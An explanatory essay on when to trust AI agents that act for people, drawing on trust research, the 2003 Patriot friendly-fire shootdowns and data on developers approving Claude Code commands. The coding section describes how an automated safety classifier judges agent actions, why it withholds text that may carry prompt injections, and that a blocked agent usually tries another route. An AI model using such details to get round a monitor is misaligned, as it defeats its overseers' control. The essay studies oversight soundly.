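# When to Trust an AI Agent That Acts for You in High-Stakes Work

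## What it means to trust an agent that acts for you

An AI agent takes actions for someone, while a chatbot only gives answers. It may send messages, run commands on a computer, spend money or bargain with a seller. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the person who decides whether to rely on it and can supervise or stop it. A private user is usually both. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, compares the arrangement to delegation inside a firm, where the principal hands over some discretion within limits, gains from the other party's skill, and gives up some direct control. He uses everyday examples, such as Microsoft's Copilot booking a restaurant or buying tickets in the background.

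*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces research on when to rely on a machine back to the computer decision aids of the 1980s, whose users tended to follow advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant.

A student who needs a professor to clarify a point about a project might tell her agent to read her meeting notes, then write and send an email. Her trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to what the agent does because she expects it to serve her ends. Her reliance is what she does, such as letting the agent send the email unread or asking to see the draft first. The agent's trustworthiness is how far it actually deserves reliance on this task, which she may not know. Her trust and reliance can differ, since she might trust the agent but still read the draft because the professor could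 remember a bad email, or distrust it but let it send the email anyway because the deadline is in five minutes.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave this task and four others to 20 computer science undergraduates, who worked with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. On scales from 1 to 5, the email produced the sharpest drop in trust (a mean of 3.10) and the strongest wish that the agent ask first (4.65). Checking whether an assignment was ready to hand in had higher stakes but no such effect, because the students could verify the result themselves. Pochampally and colleagues infer that people pull back when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. They also describe "delegation regret," in which students disliked the agent acting without a preview even when they rated the output a success. The evidence is thin, because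 the study used a single sitting, mock documents and a test email account, and only one task involved sending anything. But it does show that the same people trusted one agent to quite different degrees within 45 minutes.

### The grounds of trust

The standard account of why one person trusts another is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Under this definition, neither risk-taking nor predictability is trust on its own, though people often call them that. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it, because there is no other party. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable,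 but his employees will not risk bringing him any. Trusting an agent therefore requires more than knowing that it behaves the same way every time.

Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which a truster judges the other party:

- Ability is competence within some domain. It does not carry over by itself: a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer.
- Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it.
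- Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A firm that pursues profit at any cost is consistent, but it lacks integrity in this sense unless the truster accepts that principle.

Each of the three grounds can vary independently of the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who knows the company and has a spotless reputation but feels no attachment to a junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him. A mentor who means well but does not know what to tell whom could wreck the employee's career. They add a fourth factor, the truster's general propensity to trust, which matters most before the truster has any evidence about the other party. They built the model for two people in an organisation and warn that it may not hold for relationships in other contexts. Only evidence can show whether soldiers judge their leaders on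 the same three grounds.

Ideas about trust between people need some adapting before they apply to machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that is still the source of much of the field's vocabulary, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They sort the evidence for trust into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably it has done it), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended). They pair these with ability, integrity and benevolence respectively.

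Three worries about AI agents fall into place on this grid.

| Worry | Ground in people | Ground in automation | In the email case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Ability | Performance | How many of its earlier drafts had the facts right |
| Fairness | Integrity | Process | Whether it describes a project partner's work truthfully, and asks before sending if told to |
| Self-interest | Benevolence | Purpose | Whether its maker gains from something that costs the student |

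The first row fits most neatly, since Mayer and colleagues place fairness under integrity, together with keeping promises and discretion. Fairness differs from goodwill towards the principal, which is benevolence. They imagine a manager who lavishes resources on a favourite employee in ways that harm others, which shows strong benevolence towards the favourite but doubtful integrity. The favourite, they point out, may wonder when he will be treated as badly as the others. An agent that deceives third parties to please its user puts the user in the same position. Integrity also covers respect for the authorised scope, meaning the actions and resources the principal has allowed the agent to use. Pochampally and colleagues treat good output as a matter of ability and respect for this scope as a matter of integrity, and an agent can have one without the other.

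Self-interest is the hardest element of trust to apply to an AI agent. Lee and See note that automation lacks intentions of its own, so loyalty and benevolence, which are central to trust between people, don't obviously apply to it. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. The question then becomes whether the people who built the agent or pay for it have a conflict of interest, meaning that they gain from an outcome that is worse for the principal. "Purpose" also has a weakness as a ground for trust, because an operator who learns exactly what a shopping assistant's designers wanted may have good reason to trust it less.

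People seldom have evidence of all three kinds, so they infer sound workings from good results, and good intent from sound workings. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds and fragile when it rests on one. They also report that trust between people commonly begins with predictability and ends in faith, whereas trust in machines can begin with faith. In one experiment, operators read a description of what the automation was for and trusted its purpose at once. Anyone who installs an agent after reading its maker's product page also begins with faith in its purpose.

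### Calibration, misuse and disuse

An operator's trust in an agent should match the agent's trustworthiness on each task, not simply be high. This match is called calibration. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) credits the idea to the psychologist Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a human supervisor must set his trust at a level that matches the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") is trust below it.

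Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose one agent gets 99 emails in 100 right and another gets 80. If the student trusts both about equally, her resolution is poor, even if her average level of trust is sensible. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions, so the student might trust the agent to find a file but doubt its tone with professors. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes over time, falling when an update makes the agent worse or when the work becomes unfamiliar. The OpenClaw students showed functional specificity. The study can't establish whether they were also well calibrated, because it recorded how successful they thought the agent was, not how reliable it was on each task.

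Overtrust and undertrust are states of mind. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the corresponding behaviours "misuse", meaning overreliance on automation, and "disuse", meaning its neglect or underuse. Misuse here implies no bad intent. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused its navigation system: the system malfunctioned, nobody stepped in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers are a case of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which are more likely when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. They also define "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for what is left to the human. Automation bias, which is closely related to misuse, is the habit of following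 a machine's output instead of checking the other available evidence.

Trust influences behaviour in these directions but doesn't determine it. In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the machine on and operators' confidence in their own skill all affect whether they act on their trust. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust in the literature, which they attribute partly to authors confusing it with appropriate reliance.

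### When a check is worth its cost

Most decisions about an agent are smaller than "trust it or not". The agent proposes an action, and the operator must decide whether to look before it goes through. Expected cost gives a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the operator pays *c* for certain and still suffers the harmful actions that slip past, for a total of *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The second sum is the smaller whenever

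*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent pays a small firm's invoices and asks the owner before each payment. One payment in 200 is wrong (*p* = 0.005), and a wrong payment costs $2,000 (*L*). The owner catches 60% of wrong payments when she checks (*d* = 0.6), and each check takes $1 worth of her time. She should check, because checking prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L* = $6 per payment, well above the $1 it costs. It lowers the expected cost of errors and checking from $10 to $5 per payment, with $1 for her time and $4 for the errors she misses.

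Now suppose she is rushed and catches only one wrong payment in twenty. The product drops to 50 cents, so under the rule she should not check. This is because her check has become nearly worthless, not because the agent is any safer. The expected loss is still about $10 a payment whether she checks or not. The rule covers only whether to check, so she must work out separately whether to delegate at all. If the agent saves her $8 of labour per payment, she should stop delegating, or find a way to raise *d* (such as a callback to the supplier) or lower *L* (such as a spending cap, or a day's delay in which she can cancel). She may be able to measure *d* instead of guessing it, just as researchers can measure how often software developers catch the dangerous commands among those a coding agent asks them to approve.

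Reviewers also block actions that were fine, and *c* should include the cost of those false alarms. The formula understates the case for checking when a single failure would be ruinous, because it relies on the average loss, and a firm bankrupted by one bad payment never collects the savings on later ones.

Trust enters this rule through *p*, which depends on what the operator believes about the agent. The other three terms depend on the task, the reviewer and the stakes. Mayer and colleagues have a looser version, in which a person takes the risk when trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation. Pochampally and colleagues cite Eric Horvitz's version for the machine's own decision, in which an automated assistant should weigh the expected cost of acting against that of deferring to its user.

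### What a clean record proves

Operators usually estimate *p* from experience, most often from the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet. This is fair evidence about everyday errors but weak evidence about rare disasters.

If an agent fails each trial independently with probability *r*, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *r* that makes this chance 0.05. For small *r*, the bound is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the agent would complete *n* trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

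After 300 faultless payments, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The owner can reasonably rule out an agent that fails one time in 50, but not one that fails one time in 100, which is twice the error rate assumed above. She would need about 30,000 faultless payments to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

Combining the bound with the checking rule gives a rough estimate of how long a cautious operator should keep checking. With *p* at its upper limit of 3/*n*, checking costs more than it is expected to save once *n* exceeds 3 × *d* × *L* / *c*. For the invoices, that is 3 × 0.6 × 2,000, or 3,600 payments without an error, which takes about a year at 300 a month. If a wrong payment would cost $200,000, it is 360,000 payments, which takes a century. A less cautious operator could stop sooner, because the bound is an upper limit rather than a best guess. But the required record grows in proportion to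 the loss, so agents whose failures would do the most harm will almost never have a long enough record.

All this assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones, and with AI agents it often does not.

- Changed tasks. A record in paying regular suppliers says little about a first payment abroad. Cancro and colleagues make the same point about test scores: 99% accuracy in testing does not show whether the present case is the one in a hundred, or even whether it is the kind of case that the tests covered.
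- Updated models. When the maker replaces the model underneath, the operator has a different agent, and strictly *n* goes back to zero. The product's name and its look on the screen stay the same, so she may not notice.
- Adversaries. A fraudster who plants a false invoice does not draw at random from the payments. He looks for the one that the agent will get wrong, and a thousand honest invoices are no evidence about his.

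A failure that nobody notices also goes into the record as a success, so a reviewer with a low *d* will record too high a success rate for the agent.

### Measuring trust, and the gap between word and deed

Researchers measure trust in two main ways. They ask people about it, or they watch what people do.

Questionnaires are easy to run, and the better ones follow the theory. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has participants rate whether an AI fact-checker is competent, whether it is honest and whether its developers meant it to act in the user's best interest. These ratings correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence. Participants also rate whether they would feel comfortable acting on its information. The form labels all these items "subjective reliance", although it doesn't record whether anyone relied on the fact-checker. *Behavioral Indicators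 of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses twelve statements on a seven-point scale, from "The system is deceptive" to "The system is reliable". A low total on such items doesn't show whether people doubt the system's competence or its honesty, and those doubts call for different remedies when an agent has access to a bank account.

According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues tested two of these instruments, a 12-item scale and a three-item short form, on current AI applications. Scores on both changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. But according to the review, a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment.

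Behavioural measures count how often people delegate, accept advice, override it or check. Mayer and colleagues held that risk-taking must be measured as actual behaviour, and that monitoring the other party should count against it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly distinguishes trust, a general impression, from reliance, which people show case by case.

Measuring calibration requires knowing whether each action was harmful and calculating two separate rates: the share of harmful actions the operator approved (overreliance) and the share of harmless ones she refused (underreliance). Her overall approval rate is not enough. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them harmful, and she approves 90. Her approval rate equals the agent's reliability, but if the 90 include nine of the ten harmful actions, she has done no better than chance at telling harmful actions from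 harmless ones. To measure trust as a belief, a researcher can ask operators to state the probability that the agent will succeed, then check, for example, whether it succeeded in about 90% of the cases they gave 90%. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, found no formal analysis of this kind in any of the six studies they reviewed.

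People who say they trust an AI often still choose not to delegate fully to it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study in which 56 engineering students judged an AI's answers to questions about short videos, 392 answers in all. After each answer, the student rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose a policy for a similar future task: refuse the AI's help, use it and verify, or delegate fully. When a student's rating was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times as high. Yet in 79.3% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, the student declined to delegate fully. Even at the top rating, 37 of 64 choices were to use the AI's help and verify it.

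The checking rule partly explains this gap between trust and reliance. Someone who thinks *p* is small may still, without inconsistency, check when *L* is large or *c* is trivial, so the gap does not prove bad calibration. The rule less easily explains another result from the same experiment. At the same level of reported trust, the odds of being willing to delegate rose by about 22% with each further task. Chiatti and colleagues call this result exploratory (31 of the 56 students saw the videos in one fixed order), but it looks like people were handing over control out of habit, which a trust questionnaire would not detect.

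People also rely on AI that they don't trust much. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of the AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less, which the paper attributes to social barriers. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites an older explanation, that people delegate when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. On that account, someone with little trust in the agent will still hand over the task if they have even less confidence in themselves.

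When an AI makes mistakes, people's reported trust in it seems to fall more than their reliance on it. Fike and colleagues base this mostly on a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, the only one of the six they considered in which researchers deliberately introduced AI mistakes, so the finding deserves some caution. But it is consistent with a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, described by Mehrotra and colleagues, in which giving users information about an expert system brought their confidence closer to its true reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports that some studies treat trust as a main driver of delegation, while others find that reported trust and actual reliance diverge.

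Nearly all of this evidence concerns advice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) observes that most earlier work kept the human as the decision-maker, with the AI assisting on tasks chosen by the researchers. Even the students in the video experiment chose a policy for a future task and handed nothing over. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording "delegation traces" in real use: which parts of a task a person gives to the agent, what the person checks afterwards, and when the person takes back control. They have not yet built or tested the method.

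## Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that entered service in 1984. A battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the objects the radar tracks. The computer classifies each object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signal). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

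John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The Army's original guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraq's Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and Hawley believes this success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known dangers of automating air defence, but it had no effect.

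The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success in its main role during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes confirmed and the ninth probable. But US batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between those two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it.

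### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for them. An electronic challenge to the track brought no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

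The computer had applied its criteria, but these were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land also fit them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given what the coalition knew about Iraq's weapons.

In principle, the crew could have checked the label by challenging the aircraft's transponder, asking someone with a wider view of the airspace, or waiting to see where the track went.

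A correct reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge shows that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence of a threat, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like a missile, doesn't reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning, and the Board found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the mission. The battery could send encrypted challenges (Mode 4) but lacked the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though they could have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war generally, as it had in many training exercises.

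The crew could not easily ask anyone else, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought more information would probably have helped them recognise that an aircraft without a working IFF was friendly.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The *c* in the earlier rule was also much larger for this check than for one that takes a minute of someone's time, because the crew might have died waiting if the missile had been real.

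The Board listed eight contributory factors, including flight routes that did not account for where Patriot missiles could reach. None was a breach of orders by the crew. US Central Command, which ran the war, also found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look at any target before the system fired. According to Hawley, crews kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready.

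On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a ballistic-missile track where there was no missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

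Central Command gave a different account, in which the order to fire was deliberate. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), its investigators found that one battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for its own position. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

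The two accounts may be partly compatible. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) explains that when nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create false ballistic-missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the two radars produced the error together, so the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first. The operators treated the agreement between the two reports as strong evidence, but it would then have been very weak evidence.

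The inquiries also differed over blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command's public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, and Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

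### How supervision wears down a crew

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews at work. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), his article in Armed Forces Journal, reports the team's conclusions that designers had automated every function they could and left people with the rest, and that crews had developed automation bias. The designers' approach is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation.

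Hawley's explanation of the bias starts with boredom. While the system works, the crew has little to do except watch, and people are bad at staying alert when nothing unusual happens. Long stretches without trouble strengthen the belief that the system is always right, so checking it comes to seem unnecessary. When something does go wrong, the crew must work out what is happening before it can judge whether to step in, whereas someone who had been running the engagement by hand would already know. If the crew has one minute to decide, this may take much of it.

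Over time, crews also lose skill if they seldom control engagements themselves, as pilots do when they rely too much on automated flight controls. Simulators only partly solve this, because people are most needed in extreme situations, which are the hardest to train for. Patriot crews also had little skill to begin with. After 1991 the Army cut their training, put less experienced people in the control stations, and tended to move them to other jobs before they became proficient. Training consisted largely of rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with a person at the controls.

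This explanation fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case lost track of what mode the batteries were in, and people tend to lose that kind of awareness when a machine does most of the work. The crew that fired on the Tornado, though, were alert. They noticed the track, and the one quick check they had got no reply. They had almost no other evidence to neglect, apart from what they might have learned by waiting.

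### Overtrust, or no means of calibrating

The crews arguably trusted Patriot too much. Vane thought so, and Hawley's team listed crews' misuse of automation as one of its two main findings. Some crews also had good reason to doubt new tracks, because they had already seen false ones. The Register (2004) relayed a television report from a battery where a technician from Raytheon, the system's maker, once burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Crews had been seeing spurious ballistic missiles, some of which did not exist, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

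An operator who knows that some tracks are false still doesn't know which ones. To calibrate their trust, crews needed to know how often each kind of alarm was wrong, and the overall record was misleading. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to one in every 20,500 flights. But US batteries fired on only 11 targets in the war, and two of those, or 18%, were friendly. The 18% figure is the relevant one for a crew deciding whether to fire.

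The gap arises because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. A system that recognised every real missile and mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would have raised nine true alarms and 41 false ones over the war, so 82% of its alarms would have been wrong. The real problem was harder because several batteries could track the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

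Patriot's nine successes were all against ballistic missiles, so crews could not use them to judge whether the system was right to label the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The only time a US battery fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, it hit a friendly aircraft.

The Army had information that the crews lacked. Ding reports that operational testing had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor covered it in operators' training. Pilots seem to have been warier than the Army. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. Hawley's 1992 paper, written more than a decade before the war, is further evidence that the danger was foreseeable. However, he admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error will occur than how many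 or when.

Ding goes further and argues that more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much either, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. That seems slightly too strong for the Tornado. A crew that knew how broad the criteria were might have held fire for a few more seconds, and the track would probably have changed. But the Army had to provide that knowledge, and it had instead taught crews to trust the software, so it bears most of the responsibility for the Tornado. Responsibility for the F/A-18 is less clear. Someone gave an order without understanding or remembering its effect, but commanders had also set up an arrangement in which an order to get ready caused the system to fire.

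### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a battery often has no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. There were no more friendly-fire shootdowns, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done. The restriction, or a similar one, was still in place in 2017.

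The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This should prevent a repeat of the F/A-18 sequence as Hawley describes it, since readying a launcher no longer amounts to an order to fire. It would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down would presumably have consented.

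The Defense Science Board wanted the Army to fix Mode 4 of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, give returning aircraft safe corridors, improve the links between air-defence systems and give operators more control. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an in-flight IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out its recommendations. Ding regards greater operator control as a late remedy and would rather involve operators while engineers can still change the design, because the Army and Raytheon left most testing with users until it was too late to alter the basic concept.

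The Army improved training somewhat by adding incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team also tested "deliberate practice", a method for building expertise, with experienced operators as instructors. The results were good, and units could then buy extra training equipment. But according to the Armed Forces Journal article, there was little follow-up on the teaching method itself, which the team considered the most important part.

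Hawley doesn't give error rates from before and after, so the effect of all this is hard to judge. He does report that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had been pressing the Army for better training for years, so he is hardly neutral. But the Pentagon's director of operational testing also found that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

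### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Patriot followed rules that engineers had written. After it shot down the Tornado, investigators could identify the criteria that were too broad, and programmers could in principle tighten them. An agent built on a language model has no such list of criteria to inspect. Konaev, Huang and Chahal warn in *Trusted Partners* (2021) that machine-learning systems can perform well in stable test conditions and still fail in new situations, and that an adversary can trick them in ways people would not notice. They also point out that most research on trust in machines concerns older automation. Patriot's error rates therefore cannot be used to estimate those of present agents, and its faults were probably easier to diagnose. Many people who supervise agents also have far more than a minute to make a decision.

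The lessons about the operator's position apply better to AI agents, because they don't depend on how the machine reaches its decisions. An agent that acts unless its user objects puts the user in much the same position as a Patriot crew in automatic mode. Agreement between two copies of the same model may be weak confirmation, since both can make the same mistake. If fraud is rare, an agent that classifies nearly every transaction correctly can still be wrong about most of those it flags as fraud.

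Keeping a person in charge of the last step does not solve these problems. CNA (2018), a US military research organisation, argued from recent battlefield experience that human control over the trigger pull alone would not adequately protect civilians from autonomous weapons. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the US policy group ARI proposes certifying systems before the military awards a contract, so that the military and Congress have evidence of where a system can be trusted and where it is likely to fail. Patriot's testers had some evidence of this kind before the war, so certification would also have to ensure that crews receive the findings.

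## Software developers who approve a coding agent's commands

A coding agent writes software by acting on a developer's computer. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. A developer who supervises a coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day, nearly all of them harmless, whereas US Patriot batteries fired on 11 targets in the whole 2003 war. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published several sets of figures on how developers handle requests for approval. Claude Code's users get plenty of practice, averaging 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

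### How the agent asks for permission

In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It shows the developer the action and waits for a yes or no. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* describes several ways to reduce these prompts.

| Choice | What the developer reviews | What runs without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Most edits, shell commands and network requests | Mainly reading and searching files |
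| Allow a class of actions | Anything outside the class | For example, every file edit within the project |
| Approve a plan | A written proposal, before the agent edits any code | Depends on the mode the developer picks when approving |
| Let an automated check decide | Whatever the check refers back | Whatever the check passes |
| Skip the checks | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Allowing a class of actions can permit far more than a developer expects. A developer who is tired of approving Python scripts can allow every command that starts with "python", but a Python script can delete or upload files, so the rule permits nearly anything. Approving a plan can also permit more than expected, because choosing the first "yes" on the menu normally means the automated check, not the developer, reviews all later commands.

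*How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design of this check, which Anthropic calls auto mode. A second AI model, the classifier, judges each risky action before it runs. File reads skip the classifier because they change nothing, and edits inside the project skip it because the developer can review them later. A fast first pass answers only "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flags. The classifier receives the user's requests and the action the agent is about to run. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might sway the classifier towards a bad decision, and the files and web pages the agent has read because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them (a "prompt injection"). When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another route. After three blocks in a row, or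 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Cursor, a rival coding tool, gives its classifier access to more information. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier can open files in the project, because the safety of a command that runs a script can depend on the script's contents. This access presumably also exposes the classifier to more hostile text.

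Both companies now start new users with the automated check. Anthropic did this for most of its plans in August 2026 and later for all of them, at least in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

### More freedom and more interruptions

In February 2026, when manual approval was still the default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with no manual approval at all in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. People with about ten sessions broke in on 5% of turns, and more experienced users on about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

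Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. That would make supervision better targeted. But the figures could also reflect growing complacency, in which people stop checking because nothing bad has happened yet, as Hawley thought Patriot crews had. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns proceed without interruption.

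Developers were probably right to give the agent some of the extra freedom. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Software is also easier to check afterwards than most work, since a developer can run it and see whether it does what it should.

It is much harder to tell whether experienced users supervise well. Anthropic doesn't report how often people interrupted the sessions in which they had auto-approved everything, so the people who auto-approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. The most experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds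 that experienced users may have been attempting harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a default setting they disliked.

Claude classified the reasons people gave for interrupting. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Preventing damage was not among the common reasons, although "excessive" may cover some such cases. Interrupting would often be too late to prevent damage anyway, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a command that deletes files can finish before anyone reacts.

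So the February figures are decent evidence that experienced users steer the work as it happens, but hardly any evidence that they catch dangerous commands. Testing that requires an experiment in which the researchers know which command is dangerous.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, reports such an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The dangerous command never ran.)

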